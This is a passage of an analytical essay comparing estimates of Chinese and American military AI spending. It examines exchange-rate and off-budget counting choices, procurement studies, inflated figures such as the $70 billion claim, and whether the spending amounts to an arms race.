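These sums could easily exceed the military's own spending. ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or nearly $8 billion a year. Counting a fifth of that yearly amount as military would roughly double the $1.6 billion, but there is no obvious reason to choose a fifth rather than a twentieth or a half.

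The Pentagon also benefits from civilian investment. American companies developed the graphics processors it wants to buy in 2027 largely for commercial customers, and its budget will not show those development costs. A fair comparison would count civilian investment on both sides or on neither. Fravel and colleagues criticized a 2023 bill in Congress, the China Defense Spending Transparency Act, for including military-civil fusion and state-owned companies' defense spending in China's total but leaving out equivalent spending by American industry.

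### The dispute over total spending

The same choices about prices and uncounted spending explain why estimates of China's whole defense budget differ. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated the 2022 budget at $711 billion, while the official figure was $229 billion. According to NTD's *China's 2022 Military Spending Reaches $710 Billion, Over Triple What Beijing Announced*, she adjusted for economic differences such as cheaper labor and added what she considered "reasonable but uncounted expenditures".

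Fravel and colleagues replied that the estimates near $700 billion add off-budget items for China but not for the US, and apply general PPP rates to advanced weapons. They used separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment, and put China's spending in 2024 at $471 billion. For the US, they added veterans' benefits and homeland security to the Pentagon's budget, which gave $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. China's total is 36 to 38 percent of the US total. They also argued that if China were spending $700 billion a year, it would have more modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than it does.

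Their criticism of one-sided counting is convincing, but their ratio depends heavily on spending on veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for $369 billion of the American total, and military pensions and family support account for $79 billion of the Chinese one. If we exclude those items and count only the Coast Guard from homeland security, China's spending is about 46 percent of America's. Veterans' care is a real cost of having an army, but it has little to do with how much a country invests in new weapons or AI.

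Yerger and colleagues estimated China's military spending in 2020 at about $500 billion, or 66 percent of the US military budget. At the lower end, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, or 35 percent of the $954 billion the US spent. SIPRI includes some off-budget spending but converts China's total to dollars at market exchange rates. Fravel and colleagues wrote in an essay for War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, that the market rate may be the best single choice because it better reflects the cost of advanced weapons and leaves less room for error.

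None of these totals lists AI spending separately, so a higher total doesn't by itself mean more spending on AI. It could consist largely of spending on wages, pensions and paramilitary police.

### Pricing Chinese weapons at American cost

A December 2026 study by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, appeared to show China outspending the United States on military equipment. It estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* reported that China's lead began in 2022 at about $3 billion.

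Jackie Deal, who founded the consultancy, said the $158 billion is the study's estimate of what it would cost the United States to procure comparable systems, according to ChinaTechNews. Because the figure is not converted from what China paid, it avoids both the choice of exchange rate and the gaps in China's budget. It is also useful to American planners who want to know how much the US would have to spend to match China's purchases.

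The study's figure does not show how much China spent. China's official budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan. If equipment took 36.6 percent of it, as in China's UN report for 2022, equipment spending was about $85 billion at market exchange rates, including some R&D. The study's figure is nearly twice as high. American prices probably explain part of the difference, and spending outside the official budget probably explains another part.

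Pricing one country's purchases at another country's costs also introduces a known bias. Countries buy more of what is cheap for them, and those are the items whose value rises most at foreign prices. Robertson describes the same difficulty as substitution bias. Take an invented example in which a batch of drones costs $1 million in China and $3 million in the US, while a computing cluster costs $3 million in China and $1 million in the US:

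| | Drone batches | Clusters | Cost at Chinese prices | Cost at US prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China buys | 60 | 10 | $90 million | $190 million |
| The US buys | 10 | 60 | $190 million | $90 million |

Each country spends $90 million, but China seems to spend more than twice as much as the US at American prices and less than half as much at Chinese prices. The real differences are smaller, but a calculation at American prices will still tend to overstate China's spending relative to America's. It will overstate China's purchases further if the Chinese systems are less capable than the American ones used to price them.

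American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in the Cold War, when they estimated what Soviet forces would cost at American pay and prices. Critics objected that this made a large conscript army look enormously expensive, though the Soviet Union had chosen one partly because conscripts were cheap. In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Beaver (2024) argues that the current debate closely mirrors the one over Soviet spending. He still wants the US government to train a new generation of economists to make such estimates.

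The method also works better for ships than for AI. Analysts can count ships in satellite images and look up what a similar American ship costs, but they cannot see what software a ship carries or how well that software works.

Applying the old AI share of 1.9 percent to the new total of $158 billion gives $3.0 billion, up from $1.6 billion. This increase comes entirely from the larger total, and so partly from the use of American prices. The 1.9 percent is still a share of the number of small public contracts in 2020, and the new study does not show what share of Chinese equipment involved AI in 2024.

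The $3.0 billion also cannot be compared directly with the US request for 2027. The $58.5 billion requested for AI and command networks is almost 20 times as large, but it is for a budget three years later, Congress has not approved it, and most of it would pay for computing infrastructure over several years. The Pentagon's official AI figure for fiscal 2024, $1.8 billion, covers the right year but leaves out autonomous vehicles, which made up a third of the Chinese contracts.

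## How are the figures used in arguments about an arms race?

Before the $1.6 billion estimate existed, a figure of $70 billion for Chinese AI spending was circulating in Washington. American officials and commentators used both numbers to argue that the US was losing an arms race, or soon would be. But a gap between two budgets cannot show that there is an arms race, because in an arms race each side's spending responds to the other's.

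### The $70 billion claim

On 26 July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, told an Air Force Association breakfast that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017. She expected spending to reach at least $70 billion by 2020, which implies growth of about 80 percent a year. "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending," she said (Pawlyk, 2018, *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*).

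Jamieson did not say that the money was military, public or spent on R&D, and nobody has published the method behind her estimate. In the fuller quotation in Air & Space Forces Magazine, she gave the two figures as context for China's plan to build a domestic AI industry worth $150 billion, so they may have covered the whole Chinese market, including private companies.

Reporters and commentators compared them with the Pentagon's spending anyway. Pawlyk wrote that the Pentagon was spending "hundreds of millions" on AI, then cited figures from Govini, a data company, that imply about $2.4 billion. TNW's *China set to leapfrog US in the AI race* (2018) put US spending at "a couple billion". A year later, an opinion article in The Hill by Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned for AI research in fiscal 2020. That ratio of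 more than 17 to 1 compares a projection that may have covered an entire economy with one government department's R&D.

Careless comparison also exaggerated the growth in American spending. Acquisition Talk (2019), a blog about defense procurement, described the $4 billion as a sevenfold increase in four years. The $4 billion was Bloomberg's broader count, but the starting point was apparently the official figure for fiscal 2016, just over $600 million. The official series, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), rose about 50 percent, to $927 million.

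In December 2019 Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent a total of $2.0 to $8.4 billion on civilian and military AI R&D in 2018. This contradicts the usual reading of Jamieson's figures, that the government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. It doesn't refute the figures themselves, because Jamieson may have been measuring something else.

MIT Technology Review wrote that the new numbers "directly oppose the prevailing narrative" and that the US could be outspending China on military AI. It later corrected the article to be more cautious about the Chinese military estimate. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* noted that the lower estimate, if accurate, would undercut calls for more American investment. A month earlier, the National Security Commission on AI, a panel created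 by Congress, had said that China was investing more in AI than the US.

Some coverage overcorrected. TNW's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) took Acharya and Arnold's study to suggest that China spends "much less than the US" on military AI. But the two researchers had not analyzed American spending in any depth, and they were very uncertain about their Chinese military figure.

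### "On par" becomes a headline

The $70 billion figure was still familiar enough in 2021 that The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* compared CSET's new range for the PLA's AI spending with it. The article noted that even the top of CSET's range was far below the older figure, which had "never been substantiated".

Other outlets led with the comparison to the Pentagon. National Defense magazine ran the headline *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI*. The South China Morning Post went further in *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*; its summary said PLA spending "may be higher than America's". CSET itself linked to that story with a notice that the Chinese military "could be investing more" in AI than the United States.

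All of this has some basis in the CSET report, but the headlines didn't reflect that only the Chinese range included drones and other vehicles. The South China Morning Post article gave the missing American figure a few paragraphs down, and that figure undermines its headline. The headline was also wrong to mention research, since the estimate came from equipment contracts.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, later wrote that "Beijing matches Pentagon spending on AI" and, in the same sentence, that military-civil fusion makes China's true spending impossible to know. The second claim contradicts the first, because no one can know that the spending matches without knowing China's total.

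### The budget debate of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 President Trump wrote on Truth Social that "China is spending over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies, on their Military". Crosscheck's *Trump Overstates China’s Military Spending by Over 10x in Defense Push* (2026) quotes the post and rates the claim false. Trump was urging Congress to approve his $1.5 trillion defense request for fiscal 2027, which he said "cannot be cut", according to The Asian Age's *Need $1.5 Trillion Military Budget to Match China* (2026).

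Trump's $4 trillion figure was for the whole Chinese military, and he did not say which subsidies he meant or over what period. That sum would be roughly a fifth of China's economy. China's official defense budget for 2026 is 1.94 trillion yuan, about $280 billion, according to News Made Clear's *Does China spend more than $4 trillion a year on defense?* (2026). Even Eaglen's estimate of $711 billion for 2022, among the highest published, is less than a fifth of Trump's figure.

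Two days later CBS News published the Long Term Strategy Group's finding that China buys more military equipment than the US. ChinaTechNews, in its account of the coverage, repeated CSET's "more than $1.6 billion each year" and attributed it to a "2020 study", though the study was from 2021 and only the contracts were from 2020. The same article quoted Trump's post. Together, the two numbers would mean that China spends 0.04 percent of its military budget on AI, which is not a credible estimate.

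Trump made the argument again on 4 December at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and defense companies in California. He cited China's military build-up to justify his proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget and extended the point to AI, saying that contest would be won "before the year is done", according to The Korea Times' *Trump pushes for approval of $1.5 trillion defense budget to counter China* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the forum the next day that $1.5 trillion was "a bare minimum". He listed AI beside munitions, drones and shipbuilding, and gave reasons other than China for the spending: the war in Iran, Russia's war in Ukraine and operations against drug traffickers, as Al-Monitor's *US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026) reported.

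Congress may not approve the request. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. McDougall (2026) reports in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill is now unlikely and that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee is talking about a $1 trillion cap. The cap would be below even the ordinary part of the request, and without reconciliation the Pentagon would lose its planned source of money for AI computing.

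### Does Chinese spending call for more American spending?

The National Security Commission on AI made the most specific case for more money. In its final report, in March 2021, it called on the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI R&D by 2025. It also recommended doubling federal funding for civilian AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

The commission's $8 billion research target was about three times CSET's upper estimate of Chinese spending on military AI research, so it is hard to defend as a way of matching known Chinese spending. The commission based its case more on what it thought American forces needed to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The Pentagon still seems well short of the target. Its 2027 request includes $2.2 billion for research on AI itself, though the commission may have counted more broadly.

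Others have argued that the Pentagon is spending too little. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, thought its R&D budget was growing too slowly to close the gap with China (Defense One, 2023). He was commenting on a scorecard from Govini, which sells software to the Pentagon and so has a financial interest in the findings.

However, a gap in spending is a poor guide to what to buy, because the two governments want some different things. One of Jamieson's examples of China's lead was a set of "AI cities" that track residents by facial recognition. Nand Mulchandani, then acting head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, denied that the US was "behind in a race" for such systems, telling The Washington Times (2020) that it had chosen not to build them.

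One can also take the Chinese build-up seriously and still doubt that a larger budget is the main remedy. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, that the Pentagon should buy large numbers of cheap drones and sensors within two years to deter an attack on Taiwan. Much of their advice is to spend existing congressional appropriations faster and under looser rules. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) thinks the US could overtake China by learning and replacing failed systems faster, rather than by matching China's mobilization.

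In *The President's $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Will Not Make the Country Safer*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress, Kosiak (2026) argues that the request does not match resources to a strategy and invites waste. The Long Term Strategy Group's own findings partly support looking at how the money is divided. The group reported that the US still spends far more than China overall, but puts more of it into operations and upkeep and less into new weapons.

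### Are the estimates inflated?

Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, has called threat inflation "a major problem in evaluating China's military capabilities". He wrote this in June 2022 as a general warning about how Americans assess the PLA, more than four years before the Long Term Strategy Group's study appeared. ChinaTechNews presents it as dissent from that study, but Swaine was not checking the $158 billion figure.

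Jackie Deal, the consultancy's founder, rejected the criticism and pointed to the study's use of American costs. That answers an objection about exchange rates but not Swaine's, because an analyst who overrates a Chinese system will still price it too high.

The charge that AI spending figures are inflated is strongest against the largest ones. Acharya and Arnold showed how one kind of inflated figure arises, using China's state-backed venture capital funds, known as "guidance funds". They found 48 that seemed focused on AI or other strategic technologies, with announced targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets. At that rate, these 48 would have about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in a year, which would be unusually fast, they would spend about $40 billion across many technologies. AI's share in 2018 was probably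 $2 to $8 billion at most, and only a fraction of that would have paid for research.

The $1.6 billion figure, by contrast, could be too high or too low, so anyone who calls it inflated needs as much evidence as someone who calls it a minimum.

Exaggerating China's military spending on AI can do harm. MIT Technology Review reported experts' warnings that fear of losing to China could lead the US to neglect fundamental research in favor of military AI, and to restrict exports and international collaboration in ways that hurt American companies and scientists. Underestimating the PLA would also be harmful, and the harm could be much greater in a war. That risk is a reason to report a wide range of estimates rather than only the highest.

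### Is all AI military AI?

TNW raised a more radical objection in 2019, arguing that military AI budgets hardly matter because "all AI is military AI". It said the software that picks out clothes for Alibaba's customers could be adapted to guide missiles.

This argument is partly right, since military budgets leave out the civilian development that armies benefit from. But adapting the technology takes money and time. FPRI describes the state-directed projects, competitions and procurement contracts through which China turns civilian AI into military capability, and some of those costs fall on the military budget. Success is not guaranteed either. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study, covers the obstacles that Chinese defense experts see in developing and fielding the technology.

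By the same logic, American companies count too. According to the Congressional Research Service, US venture capitalists alone invested about $8 billion in AI in 2018, the same as Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate for the Chinese guidance funds. The two expected a like-for-like comparison that included such investment to favor the United States. So this argument makes the $1.6 billion less reassuring, but does not show that China is ahead.

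### What would an arms race look like?

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, described an arms race with a pair of equations in the 1930s. For each country:

change in own spending = k × rival's spending − a × own spending + g

The first term is the reaction to the rival, and k measures its strength. The second reflects cost, since a large budget is harder to increase. The last, g, covers every other motive, such as a grievance or a war elsewhere. An arms race in the strict sense requires k to be above zero for both countries. If it is above zero for only one, that country is reacting to the other, which is following its own plans.

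To estimate how strongly each country's military AI spending responds to the other's, researchers would need many years of spending figures for both, counted the same way throughout. Even then, a parallel rise would be weak evidence that they were reacting to each other, because AI has improved so much since 2018 that both militaries would probably be buying more of it anyway. The evidence would be better if one country raised its spending on a type of system soon after news that the other had done so, and its planning documents cited the rival's spending as the reason.

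There are many such statements on the American side, including Jamieson's and Trump's speeches. In them, leaders react to what they believe China spends, and that belief can be wrong. A figure like $70 billion can therefore lead a country to join an arms race even if no one is spending that much.

The Chinese evidence is thinner. RAND (2026) studied more than 100 articles in PLA-affiliated journals and described a goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. CSET found that the PLA regards the US as a "strong enemy" and also a role model for AI. Yue Gang, a former PLA colonel, told the South China Morning Post that the 1991 Gulf War, which American forces won quickly with precision weapons, convinced China to embrace high-tech warfare. He added that China and Russia had since focused on fields the US may have neglected, such as hypersonic weapons. These are reactions to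 American weapons and gaps in American capabilities, and none of them refers to what the Pentagon spends on AI.

Chinese officials do compare total budgets when they deny that they are racing. A defense ministry spokesperson said that China's defense spending had long been below 1.5 percent of GDP, well under the American share, and that its growth was "restrained" and served only to protect the country's sovereignty, security and development. The statement appears in Sputnik's *特朗普：中国军费创新高，美国会两院须批准1.5万亿美元军事预算* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency on Trump's post. A government in an arms race might well say the same, so the denial is weak evidence. But the public record does not show that China bases its AI spending on America's.

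Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He wrote that AI took up a very small share of military budgets and that spending was not growing at the abnormal rates typical of an arms race. He also saw AI as a general-purpose technology, more like computers than battleships or missiles. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because militaries afraid of falling behind might field systems before testing them properly.

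The 2027 request weakens his point about budgets. Bloomberg's $4 billion figure for fiscal 2020 was little more than half a percent of the Pentagon's budget, whereas the $58.5 billion for AI and command networks is about 4 percent of the 2027 request. But without the multi-year computing money, the share falls to about 1 percent. If Congress granted the money for autonomous systems, the Autonomous Warfare Group's budget would grow roughly 240-fold in one year, which would be stronger evidence of abnormal growth. The wars in Ukraine and Iran, where cheap drones strained expensive defenses, explain at least some of that request.

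Even if Congress approved the full US funding request, the available figures would show only the American side of a race. The best recent Chinese figures cover public AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, before the request was made, so they cannot show a response to it. A Chinese response would appear in PLA contracts from late 2026 onward, if the PLA keeps publishing them.
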